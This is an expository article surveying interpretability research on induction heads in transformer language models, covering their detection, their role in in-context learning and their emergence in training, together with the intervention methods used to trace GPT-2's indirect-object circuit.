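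Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, reported a more direct test in a comment published with the article by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood trained its own two-layer attention-only models and replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised versions. It then measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head (removing its contribution) the replacement avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the increase. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches avoided about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], avoided another 10 per cent, which left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

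### Random tokens

On ordinary text, attention to the right place is weak evidence of induction. A head might attend to "Potter" after "Harry" because the two often appear together in the training data. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave their model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repeat.

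Most random pairs of tokens make no sense in any language, so memorised word statistics could not predict the next token. A simpler copying head, which attends to earlier tokens that are plausible continuations, would also fail. A rule that works for any A and B can succeed because it depends only on the order of tokens in the text. The induction head is therefore a clear case of a network computing an answer rather than looking it up.

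### Defining the head by its behaviour

In larger models, MLP layers and many more paths make it hard to check W directly. To study how induction heads form in training and how much they contribute to in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues therefore defined them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

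The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated four times after a start token. It is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The copying score is calculated by passing the head's output straight through the unembedding and measuring the attended token's share of the total rise in logits across the tokens in the sample, scaled to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with the corresponding measures computed from the weights.

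Researchers still use versions of this test. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) studies models in which a language model receives speech as input vectors. It presents N = 50 random tokens twice and computes, for each head,

PM = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(t, t − N + 1)

where a(t, j) is the attention from position t to position j, and t runs from N + 1 to 2N − 1. Position t − N holds the first copy of the current token, so position t − N + 1 holds its successor. The score is averaged attention, and a perfect head gets 1. The study then counts the k heads with the highest scores as induction heads. This drops the copying half of the definition, and a list of the top k always contains k heads, however low they score.

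*Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses induction heads as an example of how people often conflate behavioural and mechanistic definitions. A high behavioural score shows that a head finds and promotes the right token, but not that it uses a previous-token head to do so. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict that removing the previous-token head will disable the induction head, but the score alone doesn't justify that prediction.

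The test could also miss induction heads. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some common confusion about induction heads* asked whether some heads might do induction on normal text but stay inactive on random tokens, which look nothing like the training data. Conversely, a head that repeats random tokens may mostly do something else on normal text. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the scores form a continuum, although some heads' scores clearly differ from chance.

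### Positions instead of predecessors

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to build an induction head, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their positions. The induction head uses these positions through Q-composition, shifting each forward by one and attending to the token there.

In the sequence D A B C A, the earlier head would find the A at position 2 and write "2" into the stream at position 5. The induction head would add 1 to this and attend to position 3, which holds B. Its attention pattern could be identical to the one in the table, with the same prefix-matching score, but its keys would need no information about the preceding tokens.

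This variant is possible only in models that add position information to the residual stream. GPT-2 does this, but models that rotate their queries and keys do not, nor do the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Wang compared GPT-2's weights and linked all its known induction heads to one previous-token head, so GPT-2 also seems to use the original mechanism.

### Matching on more than one token

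A single matching token is often poor evidence of what comes next. Almost anything may follow "of", but the last two or three words together narrow the choice, and Redwood's result shows that trained heads use some of this longer context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a head can work, using sequences in which each token's probabilities depend on the k tokens before it, with new probabilities for every sequence.

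In their construction, the first layer has k heads, which fetch the tokens one, two and up to k places back. One head in the second layer compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. Each match adds β to that earlier position's score, and β can differ among the k places. Softmax exponentiates the score, so if β is the same for every place, an earlier position with m matches gets a weight proportional to e^(mβ).

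Suppose k is 2, and the text contains one full match followed by X and five half matches followed by Y. With β = 2, the full match has a weight of e⁴, or 54.6, and the half matches together have 5e², or 36.9. Ignoring everything else, the head gives X about 60 per cent. With β = 4, X gets about 92 per cent. The head counts only exact matches when β is very large, but a moderate β lets it use partial matches when exact ones are rare. Statistical language models that predate neural ones used similar compromises, known as smoothing.

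A start token allows a second kind of smoothing. Attention to it adds the same small amount to every token's probability, so a continuation that has not yet occurred still has a nonzero probability. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in transformers they trained, including standard ones, and these models matched or outperformed the classical counting methods in settings where smoothing helps. Attention spread over imperfect matches may therefore be a sensible way to estimate the next token, and not just a noisy form of exact copying.

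Some induction heads' attention also depends on which context a match comes from. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, examined tokens whose successors depend on context. Most of the induction heads attended more to successors from the matching context. One spread its attention evenly over the contexts for the first three repetitions, then concentrated it on the matching one.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

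Copying one token at a time does not explain how a model can translate a list of words, since a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second group of heads, which copy whole words or names as units. They call these concept induction heads, as opposed to token induction heads.

The researchers looked for these heads using activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from another. Each prompt had a string of random tokens followed by a name or phrase of several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random string was then repeated, followed by "w". In a corrupted prompt, they replaced the first half with other tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt, inserted a head's output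 from the intact run at the position just before the final "w", and measured whether the probability of "ax" rose. A head that supplied only the next token would help with "w", so one that also helps with "ax" probably carries the whole word. To score token copying, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token.

In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two rankings had little overlap. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, as the standard account predicts, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the word. Some heads did both. Inserting single heads also raised the probability of the second token in random sequences, but the largest effect was at most a third as large as for real names. This suggests that concept heads carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

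Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group by replacing its outputs with their average over ordinary text. Removing the token heads from Llama-2-7b, a Meta model, ruined its ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the concept heads made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. The model could still copy English words after either removal, because either group of heads was enough. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it had been asked to repeat, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the two groups' roles was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and weaker for single-token words.

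The concept heads' output also seems largely independent of language. The researchers took this output from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". Concept heads and token-copying heads both continue a pattern from earlier in the text, but a test on random tokens detects mainly the token-copying heads.

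### Circuits below the level of heads

All these descriptions assign a job to each head, but a head's weights may contain several mechanisms at once. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) describe circuits in terms of directions in the weights. They consider tasks in which the names of tokens and the distances between relevant passages don't matter. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that if a network's weights start as a combination of certain elementary operations, such as "attend to the previous position", gradient descent on the average loss keeps them in that form.

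For a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 such directions cover the query-key products and the final output matrix. Training on repeated pairs concentrated on four of them:

- α makes the first head attend to the previous position.
- β makes the second head compare the current token with what the first head wrote.
- γ makes the output layer read the token that the second head retrieved.
- δ makes the output layer give the current token's usual partner, memorised from training.

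The directions α, β and γ form the induction circuit, and δ is a look-up table. Ablations confirmed that the network can continue new patterns with only α, β and γ, but with only δ it can give only memorised answers. When Musat and colleagues kept the weights within these four directions throughout training, the network learned in much the same way as an unrestricted one.

They also used the directions to find circuits in deeper networks trained on two-hop induction, where the model must identify what followed A and then what followed that token. They projected the trained weights onto the elementary operations and removed the operations that did not affect performance. The remaining circuits contained the necessary steps and a few "aiding" directions, which slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that keeps or discards whole heads could not have separated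 these directions from the main steps.

The theory covers attention-only networks on synthetic tasks and assumes orthogonal token embeddings and fixed value and output weights. Musat and colleagues sketch extensions to MLP layers and learned values. If a network's weights lie partly outside the chosen directions, the projection describes only part of what the network computes.

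## How much in-context learning induction heads account for

Language models usually predict a token better when more text comes before it, even though their weights stay fixed. Induction heads should contribute to this in-context learning, since a longer text contains more passages to copy from. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues went further and suggested that induction heads, including some that match similar meanings rather than identical tokens, are responsible for most of the in-context learning in large models. Their evidence is strong for small models. For large ones, later results differ depending on how researchers measure in-context learning.

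### The measure and the models

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new one. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly to mean any fall in loss as the text gets longer. They measured it as the difference in average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

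The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats, p becomes e^0.4 (about 1.5) times as large, rising, for example, from 20 to 30 per cent.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. Six were full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the other 28 were small models with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. They saved 200 snapshots of most small models during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model. They trained each model only once.

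### Removing heads from small models

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the researchers set one attention head's output to zero at a time, kept all later attention patterns unchanged, and measured the loss again. Removing a previous-token head therefore didn't change where the induction heads attended, so the test measured the effect of each head's output but not its influence on where other heads attended.

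In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the time they formed until the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score. The model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If an ablation damages that general knowledge, the context helps more, and the gap between early and late tokens widens.

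Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because their logits split into separate paths. The direct path depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. In the two-layer model that the group had already reverse-engineered, the only obvious alternative to induction heads was a simpler kind of copying head. One-layer models also have these simpler heads but show little in-context learning.

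MLP layers make the ablation results harder to interpret. An MLP mechanism might use two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing either one alone would make it look unimportant. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their ablations only suggestive of how much in-context learning induction heads account for in small models with MLPs. They had no ablations for the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to test and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33.

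### Letting one layer do induction

A standard induction head needs an earlier head to record which token came before each position. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by mixing each position's key with the key before it:

k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. In the sequence D A B C A, a head with s close to 0 gives B's position A's key. The query from the final A can then match that position, and the head can copy B.

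With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed how easily induction heads could form and in-context learning changed with it. But smeared keys would also help any other computation that uses the previous token. Even if induction is enough to produce the rise in small models, larger ones may also use other mechanisms.

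### The phase change in training

In models with at least two layers, the in-context learning score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. It also produced a bump in the loss curve, which is unusual because that curve averages over many kinds of prediction. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

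The researchers compared predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after the phase change. The models got better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". Induction heads would produce both changes.

The coincidence in timing still does not prove that induction heads cause most in-context learning. Models may learn to combine heads from different layers at this point in training, so induction heads and other useful circuits could form together. Snapshots of the full-scale models were also too far apart to show the exact order of events. New mechanisms may take over later in training even though the score stays at 0.4, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling and further gains become harder.

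The in-context learning score ended up at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, even though the large model predicted better at every position. The large model gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover, so the score misses much of what large models get from a prompt.

### From copying to more abstract patterns

If induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large models, some of them must do more than copy tokens. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens and also worked across languages. When a text repeated a sentence in several languages, the head attended to the earlier word whose translation should come next. Another head, which scored 0.94, was tested on a list with lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: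 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but a few hand-picked heads cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way. Experiments by Feucht and colleagues also complicate the hypothesis, since removing the token-copying heads left Llama-2-7b's translation intact.

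The final argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both go through the phase change, with similar scores before and after it, and the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism is responsible in both. But larger models have more heads, so during the phase change they could also form other circuits that small models have no room for.

The table shows how Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for the claim that induction heads are responsible for the majority of in-context learning.

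| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Timing in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Reverse-engineered mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Heads with abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
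| Extrapolation | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, as strong and causal for both groups of small models and medium for large ones.

### Why induction heads appear suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the phase change in two-layer attention-only models. Each prompt contained two labelled images, followed by another image from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the network had to read them from the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which made it right half the time, and later jumped to 99.99 per cent accuracy.

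To find the cause of the jump, they used a technique they call clamping. From the start of training, they supplied the activations that some finished part of the circuit would produce, and let the network learn the rest:

- With perfect attention to the previous token supplied, the jump looked much the same.
- With the first layer's whole contribution supplied, the jump took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.
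- With the whole matching operation supplied, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly.
- With the first layer and the copying supplied, the network learned to match queries with keys along a nearly smooth curve.

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts must be in place: the previous-token head, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the retrieved label. Each can develop smoothly, but together they produce an abrupt phase change. They illustrated this with a toy model that learns a product abc. The gradient for a is proportional to bc, so all three factors grow slowly while they are small, and then each speeds up the others. More image classes slowed the matching and more labels slowed the copying, and both delayed the phase change.

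Their results also show that ablating one head at a time can understate a head's importance. Removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker heads compensated. With every other second-layer head switched off, that head alone reached 98 per cent. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their own ablations could have this problem.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found a related explanation using a network with two single-head attention layers and a classifier on top. Each prompt had eight labelled items, with 32 possible labels. The network first learned slowly to pick one of the labels in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and then abruptly learned to pick the right one.

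Reddy reduced the circuit to three numbers. Let a be the strength of attention to the previous token, b the strength of matching, and c how strongly the classifier responds to the label that the head retrieves. The advantage of the right label over the other labels in the prompt, in logits, is then

z = c (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N), where y = b e^a / (e^a + N)

At the start, a, b and c are all zero. Changing any one of them alone leaves z at zero, so building the induction circuit one piece at a time does not directly reduce the loss. But increasing c also helps the classifier favour labels that are in the prompt over labels that are not. Training therefore raises c first. Raising b and a then reduces the loss too, and they grow quickly. When Reddy put every possible label in every prompt, raising c no longer had this initial benefit, and only two of six training runs found the induction solution.

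An easier partial solution can also get in the way. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Every sequence had new probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context. If symbol i has been followed by another symbol N_i times, and c_ij of those times by j, the best estimate for j with k possible symbols is

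(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

With three symbols, if j has followed i in four of six cases, the estimate is 5/9. The trained models came close to this optimum by using what Edelman and colleagues call statistical induction heads, which count the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current symbol by attending to all of them.

These models first gave every symbol the same probability, then learned to use how often each symbol occurred in the sequence, and finally switched abruptly to using which symbols followed which. Models trained on data where overall frequencies were useless reached the final stage sooner, even when tested on the original kind of data. The intermediate stage therefore seemed to delay the induction solution, unlike in Reddy's task, where a simpler strategy helped it form.

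*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this experiment assumed unlimited data, which leaves little opportunity to memorise. Where memorising is possible, in-context learning may fade. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images whose labels stayed fixed, so the answers could come from the prompt or from memory. Accuracy on new classes, which the networks could identify only from the prompt, rose early and then gradually declined as they memorised the training labels. The mechanism that forms in a phase change may therefore become less important later in training.

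### Function-vector heads

The main challenge to the hypothesis comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compares induction heads with function-vector heads. The outputs of function-vector heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. After "hot, cold; tall, short", for instance, the vector might represent "give the opposite". If researchers extract this vector and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model will often perform the task.

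To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. They scored the head by how much this replacement raised the probability of the right answer. To find induction heads, they scored each head by its attention on repeated random tokens.

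They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove heads that encode the task.

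Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by running the ablations twice. In each run they replaced the outputs of between 1 and 20 per cent of heads with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt. In the first run they removed the heads with the highest induction or function-vector scores. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads lowered it further. In the second run, when removing one type of head, they kept any that scored in the top 2 per cent for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The difference between the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

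The order was reversed on the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Induction heads thus help with general improvement over a long text, much of which comes from repeated names and phrases, while function-vector heads matter more when the model must infer a task from examples. In the smallest models, removing either group did not affect the gain much more than removing random heads did. This fits poorly with the earlier ablations in small models, though the architectures and the method of ablation differed.

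The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot prompts, though with different tasks from those in the final test. They selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They also left intact the heads that scored highly for both, so their result applies to heads that do induction and little else. A head that represents a task might still use an induction-like step to identify it.

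Changes during training suggest a link between induction heads and function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They think induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared, so induction may matter more early in training.

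### Later tests

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested whether models need induction heads to develop in-context learning that goes beyond copying. It left out the training loss on any token that an induction circuit could predict, so the models gained little from copying. These models had fewer and weaker induction heads and no clear phase change, but they could still learn to do few-shot tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for this ability, and the fact that it appears around the phase change in ordinary training is weak evidence that induction heads cause it.

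Induction heads remain important when the task is to reproduce the prompt. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to recall lists in order, and it moved correctly from one item to the next with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. But heads are only part of the mechanism, even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head damaged copying at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

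A model's design also affects how much it relies on induction. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model of about 3 billion parameters with a grown model, which began shallow and gained depth by duplicating layers, and a looped model, which ran some of its layers twice. Removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both in few-shot tasks and in predicting late tokens. Function-vector heads also remained important. The token measure has another problem, because the looped model improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model but still made worse predictions at the end of the text.

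In an informal note from September 2025, Anthropic researchers compared the features active in a model as it read the same paragraphs in English and French. The features overlapped more between the two languages in the last sentences than in the first. The overlap was smaller for unrelated paragraphs, so the increase was probably not just an effect of position. The model seems to build a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, which could also help it predict later tokens. The results are preliminary, and the researchers did not test whether induction heads contribute.

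### The search for learned optimisers

In-context learning is relevant to learned optimisers because a model that adapts to its prompt might be running an internal optimisation process. Olsson and colleagues mentioned this concern and reported that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". They added that induction heads appeared to be the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models.

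This observation is most informative about the small attention-only models, where induction heads explained almost all of the in-context learning score and left little for a hidden optimiser to explain. An induction head scores earlier positions by how well they match the current token, but it does not generate possible outputs and evaluate them against an objective, so it does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser.

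The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models and measured only losses, attention patterns and copying scores. These measurements would not show whether a model represents alternatives or compares them against a goal, so they could have missed a search process spread over MLP layers and many heads. The researchers also did not test for particular optimisation algorithms, such as gradient descent on the examples in a prompt.

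## Testing a circuit by intervention: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Ablating induction heads shows how much worse a model performs without them, but not which other components use their output. To trace a whole circuit, researchers need interventions that act on one connection at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such interventions to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The subject, "John", appears twice, and the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

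The model's score was its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the average was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Removing or replacing an activation

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. But later components may rely on the average value of that output, so zeroing it can disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant.

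The reference set matters because one name occurs twice in every sentence of this task, so an average over such sentences would still encode the repetition. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They took a separate average for each template, which preserved the grammatical role of each position.

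Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One run uses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour, and the other uses a corrupted prompt that does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes the two directions. Inserting clean activations into the corrupted run tests which ones restore the behaviour, while inserting corrupted activations into the clean run tests which ones break it. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one does no harm. If both heads are necessary, restoring one is not enough to bring the answer back, but corrupting one is enough to lose it.

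*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the metric can also change the conclusions. It recommends corrupting a prompt by swapping tokens, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave in ways it would not on ordinary inputs.

### Isolating one path

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result does not show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects. It measures the influence of one sender, such as an attention head, on one receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

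1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its original output, let the MLP layers respond, and record what the receiver would compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

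The change in logit difference in the last run measures how important that path is. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in the new prompts with three unrelated ones, which removed the information needed for the task.

### Working backwards from the answer

A simple algorithm can solve this task by finding the repeated name, suppressing it, and copying the other name. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads together carry out most of this algorithm.

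| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", which also marks the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last token and steer later heads away from the first "John" |
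| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The researchers began at the output, using path patching from each head to the logits to identify the name movers, which put 59 per cent of their attention on the indirect object on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they applied the heads' OV circuits to the residual stream at various names. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

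To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary", the researchers used path patching on the inputs to their queries. This identified four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), which attend from the last token to the second "John". Patching the paths from these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend through Q-composition. The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on duplicate-token and induction heads, mainly through V-composition.

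At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went", because "went" followed "John" the first time. This would usually make "went" more likely as the next token. In this circuit, however, the S-inhibition heads use the induction head's output as a sign that "John" is repeated and as a pointer to where it first occurred. A head's score on random tokens can therefore identify it as an induction head without showing what a particular circuit uses it for. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes the pointer. They found that previous-token heads affect the induction heads through their keys, but found no significant effect through their queries, which supports the standard induction mechanism over the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues described.

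The circuit includes only attention heads, and all the MLP layers were left in place. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first reversed the model's preference, giving a logit difference of −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between words but leaves much of the processing at each word unexplained.

### What a corrupted prompt tests

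The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" wherever it occurs, or away from the position of the first "John" whatever name is there. In ordinary sentences, both signals point to the same word, so Wang and colleagues separated them by running the model on the original sentence and replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. The table illustrates their six conditions with invented names.

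| Names in the sentence that supplies the outputs | Repeated name | Place in the opening clause | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Anna and Tom … Anna | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

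A researcher who only replaced the names would see the logit difference fall by 1.1 and learn about the name signal. One who only reversed the order of the names would see it fall by about 4.5 and learn about the position signal. The six results fit the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline. Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, while t is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

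The same method traces the position signal to the induction and duplicate-token heads. Patching these heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences instead had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8 per cent.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit C found in a model M. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference. F(C) is the same average after mean-ablating all heads outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no role.

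To be faithful, a circuit must have a logit difference, F(C), close to the full model's, F(M). The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful, but removing it would leave the full model working, because the other circuit is still there. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

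|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where "\ K" means "without the heads in K".

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gap was small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to maximise the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of this test. The sets found by the greedy search mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what was missing.

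Minimality requires every head to matter under some condition. For each head v, there should be a set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

With three S-inhibition heads removed, for instance, the circuit still scored 0.92, and removing the fourth reduced this to 0.24. For every head, there was a set of other heads such that removing the head after that set changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference. This threshold is low, and two of the backup heads barely met it, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41.

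Faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse explanation. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, had a gap of only 0.1. But removing heads at random or by whole class clearly showed that this circuit was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the right name should cause errors. They added a sentence in the middle of the prompt that mentioned the right name again, for example to say that Mary had a good day. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the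 circuit.

### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Heads that had contributed little now wrote the right name into the residual stream. Of the eight backup heads they selected, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names, and two mainly track the subject. The negative name movers also changed, and one began to support the right answer.

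This compensation is called self-repair, and it can hide a component's importance, as it did when Singh and colleagues ablated the strongest induction head. Path patching to the logits holds the other heads fixed so they can't compensate, which lets researchers detect the name movers' direct effect.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. These heads lower the logits of names that earlier heads have promoted, so removing the name movers leaves them less to suppress. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

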